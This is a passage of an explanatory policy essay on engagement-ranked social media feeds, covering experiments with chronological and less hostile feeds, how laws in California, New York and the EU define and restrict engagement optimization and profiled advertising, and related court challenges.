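If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed is angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.06 would mean that readers prefer the ranked tweet about 52% of the time. Twitter's A/B tests had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the platform longer. So people spent more time on the ranked feed even though they wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and wanted its political tweets less.

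Milli and colleagues also simulated a personalized feed that used no engagement signals. Out of roughly twenty tweets per user, they kept the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the reader also saw fewer tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that attacked neither side, the feed had much less hostility and no longer favored the reader's own side in this way.

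Nobody scrolled through the simulated feed, and a real version could be better or worse. A platform can choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might find civil ones by opponents that people would welcome. But the simulation used people's actual answers, while a platform would have to rely mostly on predicted answers, which are much less accurate.

### Ranked feeds with hostile posts moved down

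Other trials kept the engagement ranking and moved only certain posts. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes an experiment that Tiziano Piccardi and others ran with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, and left them in place for a control group.

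People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that this is comparable to about three years of the usual change in US polarization, but a ten-day experiment can't show how long the effect would last.

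Moving some posts changed people's feelings, but replacing the whole ranking on Facebook did not, possibly because the chronological feed made changes that offset each other. It showed people less uncivil content but more politics, whereas Piccardi's extension moved only hostile posts. The platforms and years also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that a limit works better than a ban.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a project by Jonathan Stray and other researchers, randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. A browser extension applied the alternatives to Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously for six months during the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.5 points.

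These effects were small, but so was the effect on use. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Changes this small are unlikely to threaten a company's business. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and many participants presumably still saw the original feeds on their phones. Both the benefits and the effects on use could be larger if the phone feeds changed too.

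A third experiment compared a chronological feed with two ranked ones on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), participants used one of three feeds for two months around a US election:

- an engagement-based feed that imitated the ranking on major platforms;
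- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified" feed that moved down very frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. But participants had to log in twice a day, so we can't know from the experiment whether the diversified feed would have made people use Bluesky less.

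### Does engagement fall by half?

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a much higher estimate of the losses from switching ranking off. On September 10, 2026, he told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that satisfaction also drops sharply, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (2026). 9to5Google's *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (2026) quotes him at greater length, including his statement that "you spend a lot less time on the platform".

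Mosseri's company, Meta, has a direct interest in the matter because it sells advertising and earns more when people use Instagram more. Australia was consulting on a law to let users switch ranking off. *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the briefing also launched a promotional series in which celebrities talk about how algorithms help them explore their interests.

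"As much as 50%" is the worst case, not the average, and engagement isn't the same as time. Someone could spend only 11% less time on Instagram, as participants did in 2020, but like half as many posts. On X, 78.9% of the people who switched to the chronological feed said they used the platform at least as much as before, compared with 80.5% of those who kept the ranked feed. A 50% drop in time would be far larger than anything these experiments found.

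Instagram has changed since 2020, however, and the loss could now be larger. Its newest-first option shows only posts from accounts the user follows, and Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* confirms that this option leaves out recommended posts. The more a person relies on recommended posts from strangers, the more they lose by switching to it. A fairer test of ranking would keep the same pool of posts and change only the order.

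The Next Web replies that less time on the platform is what supporters of the Australian bill want. That is a good answer to Mosseri's point about engagement, but not to his point about satisfaction. If people are much less happy with a chronological feed, that is a real drawback of the law. The evidence from X gives little support for a sharp drop in satisfaction, since users wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more and switching feeds had no significant effect on well-being. But people may care more about recommendations on Instagram, where they go for photos and videos, than on a platform with so much political argument. Meta could settle the question by publishing its satisfaction data and the methods behind them.

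### Do chronological feeds fill up with junk?

Mosseri also argues that companies, brands and publishers crowd out friends in a chronological feed. He is right if they post much more often than friends do. Suppose someone follows 20 friends who each post once a week and five brands that each post four times a day. The feed receives about three posts a day from friends and 20 from brands, so one post in eight comes from a friend. If the brands double their output, the share falls to one in 15.

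The Next Web blames Instagram for this, because the ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting a lot. That may explain how the habit started, but a chronological feed rewards frequent posting even more directly, since every new post goes to the top. A company can fix much of the problem without optimizing for engagement again. If the feed showed at most one post per account per day, more than a third of the posts in this example would come from friends. So Mosseri's objection is a good argument against a pure newest-first feed, but a weak one against banning engagement as a target.

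The evidence on low-quality content is mixed. In the 2020 trial, the chronological feed increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds on Facebook and by about a fifth on Instagram. This is the best evidence against dropping engagement ranking, even allowing for Meta's emergency measures. Part of the increase probably came from losing the demotions that Facebook's ranking applied to such sources. A feed could keep those demotions without ranking by predicted engagement, but the trial didn't test this.

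X's chronological feed looks better in this respect. News organizations supplied 26.7% of its posts, compared with 11.3% in the ranked feed, while political activists supplied 21.5%, compared with 27.3%. There is no sign in these figures that low-quality content had taken over, although a larger share of news doesn't necessarily mean better news. The chronological feeds on Facebook and Twitter also had less hostile content by at least one measure, with fewer uncivil posts on Facebook and less anger on Twitter.

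The trials provide very little evidence about spam. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people, so spammers had no reason to change their behavior. If a large platform switched everyone to newest first, posting every ten minutes would become an easy way to reach people, and the platform would need to limit how often accounts can post from the first day.

### Children, creators and longer periods

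None of these experiments reports effects on minors, although children are the main concern behind many proposed rules. California, for example, has banned personalized feeds for people under 16 (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). Results for adults are a poor guide to how teenagers would respond. Teenagers may find it harder to stop scrolling, which would increase the benefit of a less engaging feed, or they may move to another app.

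The experiments also didn't cover services such as TikTok, where most videos come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Showing the newest posts first makes sense when someone follows 200 accounts, but doing the same with every video uploaded to TikTok would produce something close to a random stream.

Most of the outcomes measured were also political. Annika Wells, Australia's communications minister, argues for the opt-out on other grounds, saying that platforms have optimized for engagement and attachment and "not for well-being" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). The X experiment did measure well-being and found no significant effect in seven weeks, but a general question about life satisfaction could easily miss half an hour of lost sleep. The lack of an effect on polarization is therefore no reason to think that a feed has no effect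 on sleep or compulsive use.

A larger gap is that creators in every experiment kept producing posts for an audience that mostly still had the old ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that the engagement algorithm may already have led people to write angrier tweets, which also appear in the chronological feed. Comparing the two feeds would then underestimate the algorithm's full effect. If a whole platform changed its ranking, creators might stop posting outrage, or they might find new ways to exploit the new ranking. Friends and competitors would also react. Someone bored with a chronological Instagram can open TikTok today, but couldn't switch to a ranked feed if every service had to change.

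The longest of these experiments lasted six months, which may be too short. Effects on use can reverse later, as they did in Facebook's test without quality terms. A chronological feed could improve if people gradually unfollowed accounts they didn't want to see, or it could get worse as brands learned to post more often.

A platform could learn more by changing the feed for whole countries at different times and comparing those that had switched with those that had not. Friends and local creators would then experience the change together. Creators with a worldwide audience would still post mostly for the old ranking, so the comparison would miss part of the effect until most of their audience had switched.

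## Writing a ban on engagement optimization into law

A company can stop ranking by engagement by editing its own formula, but lawmakers have to define the banned ranking in words that cover formulas they have never seen. Companies will then design their next feed to fall outside that definition. Existing and proposed laws define the ranking in five ways: by its purpose, by the signals it learns from, by the personal data it uses, by a visible feature, or by its objective or effect.

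Suppose a video service asks some viewers whether a clip was worth their time. It trains a model to predict the answers from what each viewer has watched and for how long, then shows the clips with the best predicted answers first. This "survey feed" targets satisfaction, but most of the model's information about a viewer comes from watch time. It is debatable whether a ban on engagement optimization should cover it. The feed is probably better for viewers than ranking by watch time, but if people tend to give good ratings to whatever they watched to the end, it will still favor clips that are hard to stop watching.

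### Naming the purpose or the signals

California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, comes closest to naming the optimization target. It forbids platforms to give users under 16 an "addictive feature", defined as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use" (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*). In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that companies build such features on purpose because more engagement means more ad sales.

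A ban based on purpose can cover formulas that nobody has invented yet. It can also cover all four places where a company can set a target, since a launch metric or a staff goal is good evidence of what the company intends. But purpose is hard to prove. The owner of the survey feed could truthfully say that its formula maximizes satisfaction, and YouTube's vice president of engineering has told a federal court that its recommender is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". To prove that the purpose was engagement, a prosecutor would need internal documents, such as a record that the company released only the versions with the longest sessions.

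The companies may have made that task easier. In their challenge to an earlier California law, they argued that their feeds are expression partly because employees make choices about them, such as setting engagement as the objective. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, summarizes and rejects this argument. A company that has made that argument will find it awkward to tell another court that its feed isn't intended to maximize engagement.

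As well as relying on purpose, AB 1709 names two addictive features, the "addictive feed" and autoplay, and lets the state's attorney general add others by regulation, according to Rijo. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) also lists infinite scroll, which was in an earlier draft of the bill. A California Legislature analysis shows that the draft also covered "any feature that learns from user information or behavior in order to prolong engagement". That wording describes an engagement target almost exactly, and Rijo's account of the signed law includes nothing like it.

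Courts will therefore have to decide how to read the words "intended to maximize engagement" in the final text. If a prosecutor must prove the intention separately, the law may not cover the survey feed. If the words only describe the features on the list, coverage depends on the definition of an addictive feed, which is about data.

Article 10 of the EU's proposed KIDS Act takes a second approach, which is to name the signals, and would turn off implicit ones by default for minors. The EU had already treated these signals separately in its guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the guidelines as the first regulatory framework to separate "implicit engagement signals (like scrolling or clicks)" from explicit input such as chosen preferences and survey answers. The guidelines are only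 advisory, and the European Commission presents them as help for platforms and national authorities in applying the DSA's article on minors, whereas Article 10 would be binding once the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

The survey feed can't run in its usual form under this wording, because the model would lose its record of watch time. The service could still use a teenager's own survey answers and chosen topics. That might work for a teenager who answers often, but most people answer few surveys, so many minors would get a feed based on little information about them. The default should have a large effect, since most people leave settings alone. The effect would be much smaller if the app asked every evening for permission to switch the signals back on.

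Lawmakers must also carefully define which signals are implicit and which are explicit. A like is a deliberate tap, so a company could call it explicit. If the law agreed, the company could rank by likes and still largely favor watch time, because the two are correlated. Lawmakers must also decide whose behavior counts. A chart of the week's most-watched clips uses implicit signals from millions of people, but perhaps none from the minor who sees it. A rule about signals also doesn't restrict the launch metric.

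### Naming the data, the feature or the effect

The most common wording in American law describes a feed's input rather than its purpose or signals. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, and AB 1709 both define an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts, "in whole or in part", using data linked to the viewer or the viewer's device. In New York, a platform needs a parent's consent to show such a feed to someone under 18.

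This wording clearly covers the survey feed, because a person's viewing history is information associated with that person. An investigator can check compliance without understanding the formula, by comparing the feeds of two test accounts with different viewing histories. The feeds should be the same, and if they differ, the company needs to explain why.

The same simplicity also makes the wording too broad. A feed that ranked posts only by what teenagers say they value, and not by their behavior, would still depend on information associated with them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act*, the New York definition covers feeds that use past engagement and seemingly also those that use demographics or known interests. One of AB 1709's seven exemptions covers posts that a user has explicitly and unambiguously requested. Following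 a particular creator should qualify, but it is less clear whether picking "cooking" from a list of topics would.

In another direction the wording is too narrow, since it allows a chart that shows everyone the clips with the longest average watch time.

New York's law is still untested in practice. Under New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1500* (2024), the law's definitions take effect 180 days after the attorney general issues the necessary rules, and the attorney general published proposed rules only in September 2025.

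A ban on a feature is the easiest kind to check. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1520*, in a separate article of the state's business law, defines autoplay as "when content is automatically played without any manual input from a covered user". Anyone with a phone can see whether a video starts by itself. But once autoplay is switched off, the survey feed and a feed that ranks purely by watch time both pass. So although the rule bans a feature, it only limits how a feed pursues its target.

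The fifth wording is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The article has applied since February 2025 and prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person" in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A parallel clause covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. In its 2025 guidelines on the article, the Commission gives the example of a game that uses AI to time unpredictable rewards for children so that they play compulsively.

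Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove the company's intent. It does have to prove that the system used a manipulative technique or exploited a vulnerability, that this materially distorted people's behavior, and that the distortion caused significant harm. The ban would almost certainly not cover the survey feed or most ordinary engagement-ranked feeds. Its wording suits a system built to prey on people, but works poorly against an optimization target that makes millions of teenagers lose half an hour of sleep each.

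The table applies the five wordings to the survey feed and two others, taking each wording by itself.

| Wording | Survey feed | Same most-watched chart for everyone | Feed built only from topics the user picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Caught if intent is proved | Caught if intent is proved | Caught if intent is proved |
| Signals | Caught unless the minor changes the default | Depends on whose behavior counts | Allowed |
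| Personal data | Caught | Allowed | Possibly caught |
| Feature (autoplay) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Objective or effect | Allowed without proof of manipulation and serious harm | Same | Same |

For a lawmaker who wants to remove engagement as a target, the signal wording fits best in principle. It allows the topic feed, which nobody needs to forbid, and prohibits the personalized use of watch time. The data wording prohibits more than it should but is much easier to enforce. A law could also combine the two by forbidding feeds based on personal data but exempting those that use only preferences the user has stated. SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* reports that committee members asked for both kinds of rule: a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and an end to recommendations based on profiling.

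### Rules that leave the target in place

Other laws let platforms keep engagement as a target but provide ways to restrain it. Article 38 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behavior. A feed that uses profiling can remain the default.

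An option to choose a feed without profiling has little effect if people can't find it or if the app later undoes their choice. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easy way to choose such a feed, and to stop the apps from reverting to the profiled feed afterwards.

The DSA also requires these large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors and to physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable measures against them. In February 2026 the Commission applied these duties to TikTok and preliminarily found that the app's design is addictive and breaches the DSA. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's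 screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service, for example by introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok can respond before any final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

This is the only rule discussed so far that addresses how a feed affects people, such as by keeping them up late. If the survey feed kept teenagers awake as much as a watch-time feed does, the risk duties would apply to it in the same way, whatever its formula. But the Commission took two years to reach a preliminary view of one app, TikTok, after opening its case in February 2024.

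California's SB 976, a 2024 law, bars a platform from providing an addictive feed to a user it knows is under 18 unless a parent gives verifiable consent. The platform must also give parents a tool that limits the feed to one hour a day unless they change the setting, and another that makes a non-personalized feed the default. If a parent consents, the survey feed can run unchanged.

The one-hour default resembles the cap on heavy use that Kang's model supports. It removes the platform's incentive to keep a teenager watching past the first hour, but not its incentive to make that hour as gripping as possible. It also covers only the personalized feed, so a teenager who reaches the limit can switch to a chronological one.

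TikTok's experience shows why it matters who can lift the limit. Accounts of users under 18 default to 60 minutes a day, but teenagers could continue past the limit by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on in 2024, the tool reduced use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Under SB 976, only a verified parent can change the setting, which should make the limit harder to bypass, at least in families where the parent wants it.

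The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published in November 2026, would also limit how systems pursue engagement without banning engagement as a target. It provides for controls over addictive features. If these controls depend on the user, their effect will come mostly from the default settings for new accounts.

### When a bright line costs less

A company subject to a ban on autoplay knows in advance what it may not do. Under the DSA's duty to reduce risks, whoever judges the case later decides the details. Legal scholars call the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, compared the effort each requires in his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule takes more effort to write, because lawmakers must decide its content before anyone acts. A standard takes more effort each time someone uses it, because companies, regulators and judges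 must each work out what it requires.

The rule is cheaper overall when

n × (s − r) > F

where n is the number of times people apply the law, s and r are the costs of one application under the standard and under the rule, and F is the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose that F is $5 million, that checking one new release of a feed costs $40,000 in legal and research work under the standard, and that it costs $2,000 under the rule. The rule pays for itself after 132 releases. Ten platforms that each check 20 releases a year would get there within the first year.

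Kaplow counts every decision that the law guides, and most of those never reach a court. Counting this way favors rules for feeds. Only a few companies run the largest feeds, but each changes its feed constantly and has to consider the law before each change.

But if new designs forced lawmakers to rewrite the rule every six months, the cost of each version would be spread over only 100 releases, and the standard would be cheaper. Autoplay suits a rule because it will look much the same in five years. Ranking formulas vary between companies and change within months, so a rule that named particular weights or behaviors would soon be out of date. A definition based on personal data would last longer because it doesn't depend on how the formula works.

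AB 1709 addresses this problem by settling the obvious cases itself and letting the attorney general add features as new designs appear. A standard can also become more like a rule over time. Kaplow points out that once a court has applied a standard to some kind of conduct, everyone else can learn from the decision how to behave. If the Commission makes a final decision against TikTok and the courts uphold it, other video apps will have something close to a rule about infinite scroll at night without a new law.

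Kaplow also warns against blaming rules for being crude, since a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like and a standard can be applied crudely. Rules and standards differ in whether someone decides what the law requires before or after people act. Lawmakers can't decide in advance what a company intended with its feed, which is a reason to keep purpose out of the main prohibition and use it to set the penalty.

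AB 1709 does something like this. According to Rijo, a knowing violation costs up to $50,000 for each affected minor and a negligent one up to $25,000. A platform that knowingly showed forbidden feeds to 100,000 Californian children could owe $5 billion. With penalties this large, vague wording would lead cautious companies to avoid anything that might count as a violation, including designs the legislature would have welcomed.

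### Whether a feed is speech

American platforms have fought these laws mainly on free speech grounds, under the First Amendment. They argue that choosing and arranging posts is an editorial act, like a newspaper's choice of stories. In its complaint against SB 976, Meta (2025) said that its "expressive choices" affect every feed it offers.

The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in 2024. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, it said that platforms express themselves when they exclude or demote posts that break their standards. But it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave online.

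NetChoice, a trade group, first raised that open question by challenging all of SB 976. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed most of the law to take effect, according to the California Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025). The court held that a trade group couldn't argue the point for its members because some feeds convey a platform's own message while others reflect users' preferences back at them, so a court has to examine each feed. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases in November 2025.

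On August 5, 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block the law's rules on personalized feeds. The companies had argued that each feed carries a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that nobody at the company decides which posts those are. A model selects them based on the user's history, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila also held that choosing engagement as the objective isn't itself a message.

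The ruling treats content moderation differently from personalization. When Meta removes hate speech, it applies written standards and conveys that it considers hate speech bad. SB 976 leaves companies free to do this. Davila found that moderation and personalization can be separated in each company's system, because moderation decides which posts are eligible and personalization then ranks them.

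His distinction is close to the one between a target and a limit. By this reasoning, a company's own restrictions on what its feed may show are speech, but the predicted engagement that the feed maximizes is not. American lawmakers would therefore find some limits harder to impose than a ban. Unlike a law that takes away personal data, a law that ordered platforms to move hostile political posts down, as the browser extension did in the X experiment, would interfere with moderation and regulate posts based on their content.

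TikTok replied that this logic would let a government stop the New York Times from recommending stories based on readers' stated interests, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026). Google called the ruling unprecedented. SB 976 itself doesn't apply to the newspaper, because it covers only media that users generate or share, though TikTok's example shows how far the reasoning could extend. The newspaper's editors have also chosen every story that could be recommended. A platform that includes its own judgments of quality in the ranking is a harder case. Davila wrote that some moderation doesn't make the whole feed expressive, but the appeals court may disagree.

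He refused a second time later in August, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports. The companies took their request to the Ninth Circuit in September, and California filed its answer in October. The appeal was still pending on November 6, according to Rijo (2026) in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*. In the meantime, California may enforce the rules on consent, the one-hour default and the non-personalized option. Courts have blocked other parts of SB 976, including its limits on notifications at certain hours and its default of hiding like counts. Davila's decision was preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could still show that the feed rules are unconstitutional.

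On November 4, 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits challenging AB 1709. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) lists Google's and Meta's suits in California's Northern District and TikTok's in the Central District. In its complaint, which Lecher quotes, Meta says the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech".

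The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported California in the earlier case, says in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the suits mostly repeat arguments Davila rejected. This is fair with regard to the feeds, but the new cases differ in two ways that could matter. The companies now also rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's posts, which Davila's August ruling didn't address. AB 1709 also has no exception for parental consent, so if a higher court decides that feeds are speech, it will be harder to defend than a law that has one.

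AB 1709 takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court intervenes. Meta has requested a preliminary injunction, but its filing gives no hearing date (Rijo, 2026, *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*). Meta wants the law blocked only for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so a win wouldn't automatically exempt other platforms.

### Whether the ban would help teenagers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed AB 1709 on other grounds, arguing in July 2026 that even the amended bill was a ban on social media for everyone under 16. The office of Assemblymember Lowenthal, the bill's author, replied that children can still use platforms without addictive designs and that companies can change their products to comply.

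The law's text supports Lowenthal. A platform must delete a younger user's account only if it doesn't offer a version without the addictive features. Instagram already has a newest-first option, so a version for 15-year-olds should be fairly easy to build. TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service, and a newest-first feed would work badly there because most of its videos come from strangers. Facing a possible penalty of $50,000 per child, some companies may decide that deleting accounts is safer. EFF's prediction could then come true for those apps even though the law doesn't require it.

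EFF's objection about privacy is harder to answer. To treat users under 16 differently, a platform has to check everyone's age. According to Meta, AB 1709 forbids addictive features for users of any age on a service that has no age verification system. Meta's suit doesn't challenge that clause. A ban that covered all ages would need no age checks, but it would take personalized feeds away from adults who want them. The DSA's option avoids both problems, but everyone who doesn't switch keeps the old feed.

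Meta says that its own protections, including a two-hour limit for teenagers, work better than the law. It agreed to many of them in August 2026 as part of settlements with US states. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that the settlements total $18 billion and that Meta promised changes similar to AB 1709's. If teenagers can't click past it, a time limit could help their sleep more than a new ranking does. But the settlements bind only Meta, and TikTok's passcode shows how weak a company's own limit can be. Google objects that the law would hinder YouTube's efforts to give younger users "safe, responsible, and enriching experiences". AB 1709's exemptions partly answer this objection by still letting platforms use signals about whether someone is a minor to choose suitable videos.

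The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, found that no single measure addresses all the risks of personalization and that each has drawbacks. A feed ban, for example, does not address notifications or messages from strangers. Such gaps are a good reason to combine measures, but only a weak reason to reject a feed ban, since it doesn't have to be a complete solution to be justified.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the Ninth Circuit that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The experiments with alternative feeds can't confirm or refute this, because none reported results for minors. AB 1709 could provide better evidence than either side has now. If it takes effect, 15-year-olds in California will lose personalized feeds, while 16-year-olds can keep them with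 a parent's consent. Researchers could compare sleep and app use just below and just above the cutoff, though friends on both sides of it influence one another, and some 15-year-olds will claim to be older. The comparison would be most useful if data collection began before January 1.

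## Personalized advertising: bans on profiling and limits on delivery

The feeds discussed so far earn most of their money from ads, and the EU has already banned some ads that rely on personal profiles. To see what such a ban changes, it helps to know how a platform picks an ad. When there is room for one in someone's feed, Meta holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

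total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for one action, such as a click or a purchase. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this viewer will take that action, and the quality score depends on the ad's text and images. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose two ads compete for a viewer who runs marathons. The numbers are invented.

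| | Running shoes | Phone plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per sale | $30 | $40 |
| Quality | $0.002 | $0.004 |
| Chance of a sale, predicted from the viewer's data | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| **Total value with personal data** | **$0.032** | **$0.024** |
| Chance of a sale to an average viewer | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| **Total value without personal data** | **$0.008** | **$0.020** |

The shoe ad wins if the system can use personal data, but without that data the phone plan ad wins unless the shoe seller bids more than $90 per sale. The seller could still look for runners by context, for example by advertising next to posts about marathons. If the chance of a sale there is 0.08%, the shoe ad's total value is $0.026 and it wins again.

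In all three cases, the auction picks the ad with the highest total value. A ban on profiling removes an input, so the system pursues the same target with poorer predictions.

An advertiser can also choose an audience, such as people interested in running. Banning only that choice would change little, because the platform's own delivery system would still find the runners. If the shoe seller had to target all adults, the software would still predict a 0.10% chance for this viewer and still show them the shoe ad.

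Imana and colleagues saw this happen with race. They uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and White people and targeted them with an ad for a hair product associated with Black women. Without any correction, 60% to 65% of the views went to Black users, although the advertiser had expressed no preference.

### What European law forbids

The DSA bans two kinds of profiled ads on online platforms. Article 28(2) forbids ads based on profiling when the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the viewer is a minor. Article 26(3) forbids ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. Both have applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to all others except the smallest since February 2024.

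Because any automated prediction from personal data counts as profiling, the bans cover the platform's delivery system as well as the audiences that advertisers pick. A platform may not use a 15-year-old's history to estimate how likely she is to buy running shoes, but it may show her an ad for them next to a post about marathons.

The ban for minors depends on what the platform knows about a user's age, and the DSA doesn't require platforms to collect more data to find out. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 at sign-up may therefore keep getting profiled ads. The ban on using sensitive data has a different weakness, because a system that never records an illness can still learn that people who read certain recipes buy glucose meters. The EU's Court of Justice has held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait also count as sensitive, but an inspector would have to find the inference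 inside a model with very many parameters.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which also deals with addictive design, would extend both bans to businesses that aren't online platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would forbid traders to use profiling to target ads at anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor, or to use sensitive data in profiling for ads. A mobile game or an online shop with no user posts would face much the same rules as Instagram. Platforms that the DSA already covers would stay under the DSA.

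In its impact assessment, the European Commission had favored a ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities in general, which could have protected an adult gambler or someone in debt. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the proposal leaves out this broader ban, so Article 12 is narrower. Traders also wouldn't have to process extra data to learn who is a minor.

Enforcement would be stronger, though. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread violations. Article 29 would also ban any conduct that undermines compliance with this part of the act, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

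### Meta's search for a legal basis

EU law doesn't ban profiled ads that target adults and use ordinary data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and European regulators have argued with Meta for years about which ground could justify its ads.

Meta first claimed that profiled ads were part of its contract with users. In January 2023 Ireland's privacy regulator rejected this and fined the company €390 million, after binding decisions by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. In April Meta switched to another legal ground, its "legitimate interests", which the Court of Justice undercut in July. In October the Board issued an urgent binding decision that extended Norway's ban on using either ground for these ads to the whole European Economic Area.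 This left Meta with consent as its legal ground.

The October decision took away two justifications for profiled advertising but left it legal, so Meta could continue with anyone who agreed. In November 2023 Meta asked EU users either to accept profiled ads or to pay for a version without ads, at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. Meta had some basis for charging, because the court's July ruling had mentioned an alternative offered "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

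The Commission objected under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms. In July 2024, the Commission provisionally found that users couldn't freely consent because Meta offered no version that was less personalized but otherwise equivalent (Fortune, 2024). Meta then cut the subscription price and added a free option with "less personalized ads", based mainly on what the person was looking at in the current session, along with age, sex and location. Meta said that a drop in relevance was "inevitable" with so little data, and Fortune noted that people who chose this option would get ad breaks they couldn't skip for a few seconds.

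In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaching the DMA, according to Digital Policy Alert. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* explains that the decision covers only March to November 2024, when users had to choose between consenting and paying. The Commission said the breach might be continuing under Meta's newer version of this choice. In *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, Barczentewicz criticizes the Commission's stated willingness to ignore the economic harm that enforcement does to large platforms.

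Meta changed its screens again in January 2026. The month before, the European Commission (2025) had described an "effective choice" between sharing all data for fully personalized ads and sharing less data for less personalized ads. Meta kept the paid version, according to heise online's *DMA*.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) tested Meta's new screens and concluded that they still broke the law. According to BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), users first choose between paying and seeing ads. Only those who pick ads then choose between more and less personalization, and the fully personalized option is probably preselected. Meta did remove a misleading screen that told people they were "all set" before they reached the second choice.

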